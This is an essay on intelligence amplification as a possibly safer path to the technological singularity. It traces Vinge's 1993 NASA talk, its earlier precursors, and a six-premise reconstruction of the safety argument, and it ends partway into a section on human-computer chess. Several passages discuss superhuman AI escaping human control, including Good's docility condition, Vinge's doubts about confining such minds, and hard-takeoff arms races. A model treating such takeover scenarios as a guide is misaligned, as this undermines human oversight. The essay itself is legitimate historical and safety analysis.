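# Intelligence amplification as a safer path to the singularity, from Vinge's 1993 talk onward

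## Vinge's 1993 talk and its idea of a singularity

Intelligence amplification means reaching greater-than-human intelligence by extending people, chiefly through computer interfaces and networks, so that a human mind remains a working part of the result. In March 1993 the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared it with the more familiar idea of a thinking machine with no human mind in it, in a talk titled *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to produce minds superior to ours within a few decades and did not believe that anyone could stop it, which left the question of whether some ways of getting there were better than others. He had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he said in the talk that he could not show this.

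### The speaker and the symposium

Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to the *SF Encyclopedia*'s entry *Vinge, Vernor*. He specialised in distributed computing and computer architecture. By 1993 he had been writing fiction about enhanced minds for almost thirty years. The hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee to whom experimenters have given human intelligence, and his novella *True Names* (1981) inspired many of the people who built the early online world. He first wrote about the Singularity in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

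Vinge gave the 1993 talk at a symposium organised by Vision-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland who wanted somewhere to discuss ideas too speculative for ordinary project planning. The center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium, which met on 30–31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, according to the organisers' foreword to the published proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). NASA's catalogue record for *Vision 21* (1993) places the meeting at the Lewis center itself, but the foreword is the better authority because it comes from the people who ran the event. The organisers looked for keynote speakers with a reputation in two fields. Besides Vinge, they chose Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Carol Stoker, who worked on telerobotics and Mars at NASA; and Myron Krueger, one of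 the founders of virtual reality. The speakers also held a panel discussion.

According to the catalogue record, the meeting was held to think about the technologies that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge's abstract predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

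Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and human forecasts stop working, so that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only way to test a variation is to let it live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads by asking "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from animals. It could also design minds more intelligent than itself, and these would arrive even sooner.

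Vinge distinguished this from fast technical change in general. Stan Ulam recalled his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge said that without superhuman minds, such progress would produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. His idea was closer to that of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge accepted this mechanism but objected to Good's picture of the machine as an invention that serves its makers, arguing that it would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

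In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) later explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity fails, and that nothing need become infinite there. He also took from physics the sense of a place beyond which things are intrinsically harder to know.

Vinge named four routes by which science might bring the event about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
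- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

People remain part of the result in the last two routes, and at least partly in the second. Having several routes also mattered to his forecast, since one could fail without the others failing. He said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From that trend he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for always placing their breakthrough thirty years ahead, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the range in 2003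 and still held to it in a talk at an AI conference (Vinge, 2010).

Vinge did not treat the singularity as certain. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If they were right, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever become aware.

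By 2003, Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, which concerns software. In notes from that year, printed in his *Technological Singularity* (2013), he suggested that people might get the raw computing power but never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the most a software system can achieve grows with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only slow, linear gains in software. Vinge offered no measurements for the law. If it holds, his hardware trend could continue exactly as he expected and still not produce a Singularity.

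### Why he did not propose a ban

Vinge argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings an immediate economic, military or even artistic advantage, long before anyone builds a superhuman mind. Anyone who stops therefore immediately falls behind rivals who continue, and a law against the research would merely ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it.

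Vinge's argument is brief, given how much depends on it. His only examples of such laws came from fiction, among them the prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. If all governments were that frightened, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a builder whom no government could control. Vinge did not ask how likely either was, or whether inspections could catch them. In September 2005, he still saw very good arguments that banning forms of research was futile.

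Vinge also distrusted proposals to confine a superhuman machine or to build rules into its mind. Because he doubted both prevention and control, he asked how bad the outcome could be and answered "pretty bad". He thought human extinction was possible but not necessarily the most frightening outcome, given how humans treat animals.

People could still influence how the singularity began. Vinge compared it to an avalanche, which small events can set off. He said that people would be the ones to start it, and that they had some freedom to choose starting conditions less hostile to them than others. He admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. In his discussion of amplification, which directly follows that admission, he looked for a better route among several that he expected people to take anyway.

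### Kinds of superhuman mind and speeds of arrival

How strange the outcome would be depends on what "superhuman" means. By weak superhumanity Vinge meant a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human brain. In his example it runs a million times faster, so it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one ordinary day. Strong superhumanity is superior in kind as well as in speed. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

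The example supports his claim that human forecasts will fail. A novelist can imagine a person who has a century to prepare each reply, because a person could still give those replies, but nobody can imagine the replies of a mind that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. He added in passing that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. This matters for amplification because an amplifier might change how a mind works as well as how fast it runs.

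The talk has no terms for the speed of the transition, although phrases such as "in the blink of an eye" suggest something abrupt. In the 2003 notes Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, shortened the hard takeoff to a few days or even hours and the soft one to years. That September he described a hard takeoff as taking perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and a soft one as taking years, with room for dispute about when it had begun and ended.

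He derived none of these numbers from a model, and their exact values are not very important. The contrast matters because a soft takeoff would allow planning and careful experiment, while a hard takeoff would leave almost no time to plan. In the worst hard takeoff Vinge imagined, two nation-states race each other to superhuman power, the equivalent of decades of espionage takes place in the last few hours, and human judgment gives way to some very destructive goals. By 2005 he saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

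### The text and its early readers

The talk exists in three main versions, and the differences matter when quoting it. The earliest is the paper in the NASA proceedings, which Vinge also put on his own website. The second appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, an American magazine of tools and ideas. Stewart Brand, the guest editor, had asked Vinge for his current views on the Singularity. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Brand recalled that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The contents page of *Whole Earth Review* (1993) lists a companion piece, William Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", directly after Vinge's article.

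Some of Vinge's most attentive readers were the Extropians, a transhumanist movement whose members wanted people to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. They organised around the magazine *Extropy* and an email list, and debated Vinge's ideas through the 1990s. They generally welcomed the prospect of becoming more than human, so they disagreed with him mostly about how it would happen and who would get there first.

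The third version includes notes that Vinge wrote on his essay in 2003. Charlie Stross (2002), a science-fiction writer, told the Extropians' list that *Whole Earth* planned to devote its spring 2003 issue to the Singularity and had invited Vinge to contribute. In July 2003, David Langford reported in *The Infinite Matrix* that lack of money had delayed the issue, and it was never published. Given the dates, Vinge probably wrote his notes for that issue. They reached a wider public in 2013, when Max More and Natasha Vita-More included the annotated essay in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

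The anthology credits the NASA talk, but its wording largely follows the magazine. The NASA and magazine versions differ slightly, and some of the differences concern amplification. In the proceedings Vinge said that he did not want AI research "ignored or less funded"; the magazine text has only "ignored". Both the magazine and the anthology omit the NASA text's aside about rewiring the dog's mind and its sentence conceding that even an internet that woke up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare. In the 2003 notes, Vinge adds that he reread Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had already suggested a symbiosis of humans and machines as a possible step towards the ultraintelligent machine.

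## What intelligence amplification meant

Vinge said that computer networks and human-computer interfaces seemed more mundane than AI but could also lead to the Singularity. He called "this contrasting approach" Intelligence Amplification. He added that whenever people become better at getting information and passing it on, they have "in some sense" achieved an increase over natural intelligence.

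Taken literally, intelligence amplification includes anything that makes its users even slightly more intelligent, such as a telephone or a good index. It therefore comes in degrees, and most of it falls far short of anything superhuman. Vinge intended the term to be this broad. He thought amplification was already under way, mostly through the work of developers who did not see it as such, and he wanted people to recognise that work on networks and interfaces could prove as profound and as wild as AI. He also did not treat the two fields as separate, since advances in each would often be useful in the other.

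The meaning of "intelligence amplification" changed over time. In 1993 it covered networks and interfaces, and Vinge did not clearly include his biological route. At the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) said amplification might occur as the radical endpoint of interface research or as the outcome of bioscience research. The same list had a separate entry for an internet that comes alive by itself. The later usage therefore includes biology, but whether it includes networks is less clear, although later in the talk he still paired "IA and the Internet" as sources of help.

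### The projects he proposed

After giving his definition, Vinge listed projects that ordinary computer science departments could take on. The list includes chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and six other items.

Vinge began with problems that people usually leave to machines, such as hill climbing. A hill-climbing program looks for the best setting of many variables by trying small changes and keeping those that improve the result. The machine can take millions of steps, but it may stop at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Vinge wanted the human to contribute intuition about the search. Nobody can directly picture how the result varies with more than three variables, so he expected the interesting work to lie in the displays and controls given to the human partner.

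In art, the machine would generate images and the human would supply aesthetic judgment. Many existing tools saved artists labour, but Vinge wanted "a greater merging of competence". His example was the computer artist Karl Sims, who worked on interactive evolution, in which a program breeds variations and a person picks which survive to the next round.

Vinge complained that decision support systems, then popular products, were too much like oracles that answered users' questions. He proposed more symmetrical systems in which the user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user. He also wanted interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer. These would let people and computers work together for more of the day without changing how they divided the work. Vinge noted that companies were already spending heavily on such interfaces because the economic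 advantages were so obvious.

The last two projects connect people to one another. Office networks already ran "groupware", software for teams, and Vinge suggested treating a team and its software as a "combination organism". The members would contribute their expertise. The software would keep the discussion on its subject, give everyone the same records and separate members' knowledge from their egos. He compared the goal to inventing a new "Rules of Order". He meant this for working teams and warned that in a political meeting such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". The two settings are hard to separate, since working teams also argue about who decides. Vinge's annotated version of the essay omits the warning.

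Vinge thought progress was fastest on the Internet, and that it might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list. Millions of people would be its intelligent components, and the machines would supply connections, storage and speed. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where the people who maintained computers traded solutions. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity without this "group mind". In his 2003 notes he asked whether such a compound creature would be self-aware, and wondered whether intelligence might require self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes.

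### Connecting computers to brains

Vinge also proposed composite systems that would use living things for functions engineers did not yet understand well enough to build. Prosthetic limbs were the nearest step, because they had a market and researchers could already make devices that pass signals between nerves and silicon.

Direct links into the brain might be feasible at low data rates. Surgeons might not have to choose exactly the right neurons, because people learn flexibly and the patient's brain could adapt to the connection it got. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. At eight bits to a character, that is about twelve characters a second, roughly the pace of ordinary speech. Such a link would restore an ability that most people have, but would not by itself take anyone beyond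 the human range.

Vinge thought the optic nerve could carry about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times the lower rate, but he did not explain how he got either figure. To use the optic nerve, researchers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new high-speed channel while leaving the brain's existing paths in place would be far harder, and he was sure that pushing a grid of receivers into an already developed brain would not work.

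He therefore suggested placing the grid while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. He expected no success in amplification during the first years, though scientists who study brain development might learn from the experiments. In the long run, the experiments might produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

An animal of this kind would not have a human mind, so the experiments are research towards amplification rather than examples of it. Vinge did not propose extending them to human embryos. But if the grid has to be there from the start, the fastest connections he described would be available only to people not yet born, and not to the adults planning for the Singularity.

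### Earlier versions of the idea

The phrase is older than Vinge's talk. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) compared thought with physical power. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but machinery may give him a thousand. An amplifier of the same ratio would let a person apply an IQ of a million to a problem.

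Ashby treated intelligence as a matter of selection. Random noise will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking out a right one. He amplified selection by splitting it into two stages. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and chooses one, which is a selection of one bit. His choice determines which of the 50,000 numbers in the directory his secretary then looks up, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

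A designer could do the same with an economy by specifying conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and building a machine that rejects arrangements until it reaches one that meets them. Ashby's Homeostat worked on this principle on a small scale. It tried settings at random, from about 300,000 combinations, until four needles came to rest at the centre.

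Such a search could finish in a reasonable time if the machine could settle each component of the problem separately. A problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to ever try. Settling the components one at a time would take only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems would break up at least partly in this way, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

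Once built, Ashby's machine selects without further input from its designer, so in Vinge's terms it is closer to pure AI than to amplification, despite the name. Ashby worried that civilisation was getting out of hand, but he offered the machine as a remedy. He did not discuss any danger from it, such as the possibility that it would select an arrangement that met every stated condition but was intolerable in some other respect.

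The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, came much closer to what Vinge had in mind. He borrowed "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two dissimilar organisms living in close association, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. In his partnership, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. To find out how much routine work there was, he recorded how he spent his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He knew that one subject was an inadequate sample.

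Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and said people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A group studying the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in history, and he did not treat what came after as a danger.

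*Augmenting Human Intellect*, by the Stanford Research Institute engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer, his "clerk", does the calculations, such as working out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also counted language, working methods and training as means of augmentation, so in his view any educated adult is already heavily augmented.

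Engelbart knew Ashby's term and at first rejected it, because he did not aim to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of trained person, tools and methods. On this account, a person could be part of a superhuman system and still have ordinary intelligence when not using its tools. Vinge instead wrote of interfaces so intimate that the *users* count as superhumanly intelligent.

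Engelbart also recommended that groups of four to six programmers develop tools for their own programming, then use the improved tools to develop better ones. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion involves a similar loop, but with machines designing better machines. Engelbart's programmers would have to learn each new set of tools before they could build the next, which would presumably limit the pace.

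Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he considered machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation and humans more imaginative. Licklider had expected humans and machines to work in partnership before machines became independent, and the interim symbiosis that Vinge pointed out in his 2003 notes fits that order.

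Good raised the question of safety when he said that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper. But his condition applies to the machine, and Vinge does not report in his note that Good saw symbiosis as a way to meet it. Engelbart, introducing his research programme, called the possible consequences "most exciting and assumedly beneficial". Engelbart, Ashby and Licklider all recommended their schemes as ways to solve harder problems. Vinge also asked whether amplification might be a safer way to reach superhuman intelligence.

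### Where amplification ends

Vinge gave no rule for telling an amplified person from an AI with people nearby. One possible test is whether the system would lose something it depends on if the human were removed. An architect at Engelbart's screen counts as amplified, because the computer would have no building to design without him. Ashby's machine fails the test because it needs no person once it is running. The test gives less clear answers in other cases.

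Vinge's example was a PhD with a good workstation. He thought this pair could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence, even without a network connection. In 1993 the pair passed the removal test, because the workstation could not have taken the exam alone. Full marks would show only that the pair had exceeded the test's range, not that it was superhuman, because intelligence tests are meant to distinguish unaided humans from one another.

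The result could also change even if the PhD stayed the same. If later software could get full marks by itself, removing the person would not lower the score on this task. Whether a partnership counts as amplification therefore depends on the task and on how good the machines have become. One of Vinge's precedents for amplification illustrates the problem. He cited the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If Cairns-Smith was right, biological life eventually stopped needing the crystals.

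A person who only approves a machine's answers is a harder case. The results get worse without her if she recognises and rejects bad answers, but not if she approves everything. Ashby's measure of selection helps with the cases in between. Someone who rejects half of the answers contributes one bit of selection per answer, the most a yes or no can carry, while someone who rejects one in a hundred contributes about 0.08 bits.

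That count doesn't measure how much a rare rejection is worth. Licklider thought that dealing with very improbable situations was one of the human operator's most important functions, because such situations, taken together, are too likely to neglect. An employer or a court might also insist on human approval for its own sake. Removing the approver would then deprive the answers of authority without making them any worse, and the removal test doesn't specify whether that loss counts.

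Licklider described large control systems in which the operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate, and he suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". These systems pass the removal test, since they would stop working properly without their operators. But Licklider denied that they were symbiotic, because the operators were "there more to help than to be helped". A system can therefore pass the removal test without serving people or taking direction from them.

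A group that outperforms its members can need people without needing any particular person. A network with no members has nobody to connect, but it may carry on almost unchanged after losing one, such as a single user among the Internet's millions. A well-run committee may also outperform its members without any computers. Engelbart would have counted the committee as augmented, because he included working methods, but Vinge's label of networks and interfaces does not clearly cover it.

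The test does not work for an uploaded mind, a working copy of a person's brain that runs as software, because there is no separate human to take away. Vinge does not mention uploading among his four routes. Its classification depends on what the copy is. An upload is an extreme form of amplification if the copy is a human mind, but pure AI if it is only a program modelled on one. Biological enhancement poses a milder version of the problem, because there is no machine to separate from the person.

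A mind's origin may matter more for safety than which of these labels it gets. An upload or an enhanced person would start with a particular human being's memories, attachments and evolved dispositions, while a designed mind would start with what its makers gave it.

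## Why amplification looked safer

Human memories and attachments seem a good reason to expect better treatment from an enhanced person than from a machine. Vinge was attracted to the idea but never settled on one argument for it. In 1993 he said that amplification would let people take part in what was happening. In 2005 he argued that it could help researchers keep up with events, and in 2010 he described a combined mind whose human part supplies the goals. He did not claim in any of the three talks that amplification is safe.

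### The withdrawn hope

After listing his proposed amplification projects in 1993, Vinge said he had originally hoped that the discussion would "yield some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", because amplification "allows our participation" in a kind of transcendence. But he was sure only that the proposals "should be considered, that they may give us more options". He found some of them a little scary on their face, then discussed the dangers of an amplified elite and of evolutionary baggage, the inherited dispositions that make people treat competition as deadly.

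Having more routes to superhuman intelligence is less useful than having a safer one. A second route helps if the first looks bad and people can still switch, but it also adds another way for superhuman minds to arise. Vinge could welcome the extra routes because he thought the Singularity would come anyway if it was possible at all.

Vinge was more confident that amplification would be easy. He thought it "very likely" a much easier road than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Engineers could build on the human mind without first having to understand it and recreate it in a machine. This argument is about feasibility, and it would bear on safety only if amplification also produced superhuman intelligence before pure AI did.

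### Taking part

Vinge did not explain in that passage how participation would make anyone safer. He came closest in the next part of the talk, where he asked what people would want if they could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes. He answered that humans would "become their own successors" and "whatever injustice occurs would be tempered by our knowledge of our roots". For unaltered people, the goal would be benign treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

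This describes the best outcome, and Vinge did not say that amplification would produce it. If humans become their own successors, nothing alien replaces them. That matters a great deal to the people who are amplified, but it would be just as true if they treated everyone else badly. Unaltered people would have to rely on the hope that someone who remembers being ordinary will treat them more kindly, and remembering doesn't guarantee sympathy. If the sympathy failed, they would have no power to protect themselves, because they would only appear to be masters.

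Vinge also expected research into amplification to improve our understanding of what ethics could mean among such minds. He saw a hint of this in the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to I. J. Good and which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Amplified people would have a motive to follow the rule if they expected even greater minds to come after them. Vinge called it a wonderful idea, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it and that the payoff was hard to state.

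### Keeping up

Vinge made his explicit case for amplification at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. The conference's theme was artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, according to *Accelerating Change 2005*, an account by Udell (2005), who also spoke there. Udell wrote that everyone there agreed they wanted a soft takeoff, "not that we'll have a choice, mind you".

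Under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", Vinge said that amplification had an "intuitive attractiveness", both by itself and combined with other paths. Thousands of researchers were already working on it. He thought amplification might let researchers "keep up as events slide closer and closer to the edge of the runaway". Together with the Internet, it might also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow developments and offer safe counsel. He considered humanity as a whole already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

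The argument about keeping up depends on the gap in intelligence between observers and what they are observing. Udell recorded Vinge's example of this gap, in which a visitor could explain the present day to Mark Twain in an afternoon, and Twain would enjoy it, but nobody could explain any of it to a goldfish. Amplified researchers might remain able to understand new developments for longer, as Twain could.

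Vinge conceded that this "might not slow the transition", although a soft takeoff is by definition a slow one. Amplification could still help by fitting more thought into the same number of hours. If a takeoff lasted 100 hours, researchers who thought a hundred times faster than normal would have 10,000 hours of thinking time, or nearly fourteen months. But the interfaces that Vinge proposed in 1993 would mostly speed up searching, calculating and communicating. If researchers still made judgments at the brain's normal speed, they would have only 100 hours for judgment, though it would be better informed. The takeoff would be just as hard for everyone else, who would still have 100 ordinary hours.

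Vinge later narrowed the claim. In his conference talk *Species of Mind* (2010), he said that people with near-term enhancements were in a position to keep up with "early events, perhaps even influence them", but he said nothing about keeping up with later ones.

### Supplying the goals

In the same talk, Vinge paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin on how computers and the human intellect might be closely coupled. The computers would form a "neo-neocortex", an addition to the brain's outer layer, and provide processing power that could grow as needed. The organic part would provide what people have always been good at, "desire, setting goals and aims". Licklider had given people a similar role in 1960, though he expected it to be temporary.

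The division is reassuring because the machine part would have no aims of its own to pursue against people. But setting a goal determines only part of what happens, which was also the weakness of Ashby's economic machine. The human part would therefore have to judge results as well as set aims, even as the machine part's processing power kept growing.

An article in MIT Technology Review raised a related difficulty about minds that build more intelligent minds. A more intelligent being may see many more possibilities, and some may distract it from its original goals. The article concluded that motivation would have to be amplified along with intelligence, but in the arrangement Vinge described, only processing power grows.

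Brin later surveyed the routes to machine intelligence in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* and did not treat amplification as the safe choice. He listed methods from drugs and prosthetics to genetic changes and links with computers, and thought that all of them offered "both alluring and scary scenarios". He looked for a soft landing in placing machine minds in childlike bodies and raising them in human homes. He argued that people have long experience of raising children who turn out tougher and smarter than their parents, and that these children almost never try to destroy everyone.

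### How a hope became a thesis

In 2010 Vinge reported that many Singularity enthusiasts regarded amplification as "a safe and comforting path". They reasoned that if you are getting smarter yourself, the Singularity might be as easy to understand and navigate as past technological revolutions. Vinge immediately qualified this belief. He also said that for twenty years the enthusiasts had concentrated on human-centred possibilities, such as amplification, uploading and virtual reality.

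Nobody seems to have recorded how others came to believe amplification was safer when Vinge had withdrawn that hope, so any explanation is partly a guess. The structure of the 1993 talk may be responsible. Vinge introduced amplification just after saying that people could choose less hostile starting conditions, and then set out a long list of projects. He withdrew the hope in a few lines at the end, so a reader who remembered only the general direction would remember a recommendation. The wording is probably not responsible, since he kept the "Alas" that introduces the withdrawal in the magazine version. The 2005 talk did recommend amplification, with reservations, and readers can easily read that recommendation back into the more famous 1993 text.

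A writer in Discover credited the philosopher David Chalmers with a similar idea, an "augmentation-based Singularity survival strategy", and proposed re-imagining the Singularity itself as the progressive augmentation of the human mind.

### The argument in full

Vinge never set out the case step by step. Put together from his talks, the argument that amplification is the safer path needs six premises:

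1. Superhuman intelligence will come, whether or not people want it.
2. Amplification can reach it.
3. The human part keeps steering.
4. What steers is humane.
5. It stays humane as the mind grows.
6. Amplification arrives in time.

Premise 1 rests on Vinge's claim that bans would fail. If bans could work, people could decline to build superhuman minds of any kind. Because the conclusion is that amplification is *safer*, premise 4 requires the person who steers to be more humane than a designed mind would be, and even a fairly decent person might not be. "In time" in premise 6 means before pure AI takes events out of human hands.

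The argument also depends on all of its premises being true. Someone who gave each of premises 2 to 6 an 80 per cent chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones held, would give all five only about a 33 per cent chance. The argument would then no longer be grounds for expecting amplification to go well. It might still go well for some other reason, so the remaining 67 per cent is not the probability that amplification is dangerous.

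Each of Vinge's three arguments supports one of the premises and takes most of the others for granted.

| Premise | Participation (1993) | Keeping up (2005) | Human goals (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superhuman intelligence will come | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |
| 2. Amplification can reach it | Assumes | Needs only in part | Assumes |
| 3. The human part keeps steering | Assumes | Supports | Supports |
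| 4. What steers is humane | Supports | Assumes | Assumes |
| 5. It stays humane as the mind grows | Assumes | Hardly needs | Assumes |
| 6. Amplification arrives in time | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |

People can participate without controlling what happens, as a passenger takes part in a journey without steering, so participation depends on premise 3 only when it is used as an argument for safety. Knowledge of our roots can temper an injustice only if those who have that knowledge can affect what happens. The hope that it will do so also depends on premise 5, because the memory of having been ordinary must still influence a mind that has grown far beyond that state.

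Keeping up requires less in some respects. The researchers have to follow events up to the point where the runaway begins. They might manage that without becoming superhuman, and their minds would not yet have grown much. They might also be steering a machine that someone else had built, so for this argument premise 3 concerns their influence over events more than control within a single combined mind.

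None of the three gives a reason to believe premise 6. The closest Vinge came was his separate claim that amplification is the easier route.

### Gradual and abrupt amplification

Vinge linked amplification to a soft takeoff because he thought a hard one might be beyond any rational planning. If people could neither ban the research nor plan for a sudden event, they could still favour developments that tend to come in steps, as amplification already did. In an IEEE Spectrum essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that a takeoff within hours was possible. He cited the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the Internet in 2003, and how much faster early humans could change things than other animals could. The worm spread quickly because any vulnerable computer could run a copy at once, whereas people have to learn to use a new tool, which presumably makes amplification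 slower.

In the same essay (the abridged text of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity*, 2008), Vinge imagined combining Internet search, mathematics and modelling software with a head-up display to give the user "a kind of synthetic intuition" about the surroundings. If a company sold a slightly better version every year, users could find out how it affected their judgment before the next one appeared, and rivals could buy it too. This gradual progress would match the soft takeoff that Vinge wanted, as long as the improvements stayed small.

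Genetic enhancements might not stay small. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce described enhancement of single genes, then clusters of genes, and eventually hundreds of genes. People would use narrow AI to debug their own genetic code, in "a positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement". Pearce expected people to modify themselves, so each round would not have to wait for children to grow up, as it would if the changes worked only in embryos.

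In an abrupt case, a secret military laboratory might find an interface that makes a dozen officers superhumanly intelligent within a week. This would count as amplification, because human minds would remain a working part of the result. But only twelve people would take part, nobody outside the laboratory could keep up with them, and their goals would be those of officers in an arms race. The scenario is close to Vinge's worst one, since the arms race he described in his 2003 notes was for "superhuman power" and did not have to involve a thinking machine. He accepted in 2005 that nobody could ban secret military research into amplification. In 2010 he judged that extreme amplification would not be "especially safe" if it happened abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but added that it could also proceed gradually.

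Amplification can happen abruptly, and a transition can be gradual without it. Vinge's example of a soft takeoff, in April 2005, was the spread of small networked processors through the physical world, which might leave time to plan and "to create good feeling with the new entities". Brin's robot children would also take years to grow up. In these cases the protection comes mainly from the slow pace, which gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

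However, Vinge described the paths as "concurrent and interacting", and going slowly on one does not slow the others. After a decade of careful improvements to head-up displays, an AI project elsewhere could still start a hard takeoff. Going slowly makes it easier for people to keep steering, as premise 3 requires, but it also makes amplification more likely to arrive too late for premise 6.

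## Whether people stay useful in human-machine teams

At the 1993 symposium, two of Vinge's fellow speakers doubted that people would remain useful partners to machines for long. Their doubt bears directly on premise 3, that the human part keeps steering. In the panel discussion, which NASA printed with the papers, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, suggested that computers were most useful as intelligence enhancers, with people and computers each doing what the other does badly. Myron Krueger answered, "That may be an intermediate stage," and Hans Moravec agreed.

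Krueger later gave an example of how the stage might end. He thought it would be relatively easy to have Karl Sims's image-breeding program model the judgments of the person who picks the survivors, so that it could select for beauty by itself. Moravec had seen software take over a similar kind of selection from people in robotics. In the 1970s, researchers tuned a few settings in each vision program by hand. By 1993 the best programs had several thousand settings, and an outer program tried different values and kept the ones that worked.

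Machines also have an advantage in scale. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that the human side of a network can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". He still hoped that something like humanity could guide further progress. People could guide a much larger machine side, but their share of the work would shrink as it grew.

### Human-computer chess

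Chess is the best test of these doubts, because people kept playing alongside machines that had overtaken them. I. J. Good proposed human-computer chess teams in 1965, and Vinge did so again in 1993, when programs could already beat almost all humans. Vinge wanted to know how a human could use that power "to get something even better". He hoped that letting such teams into tournaments would encourage research on amplification, as letting computers in had done for AI.

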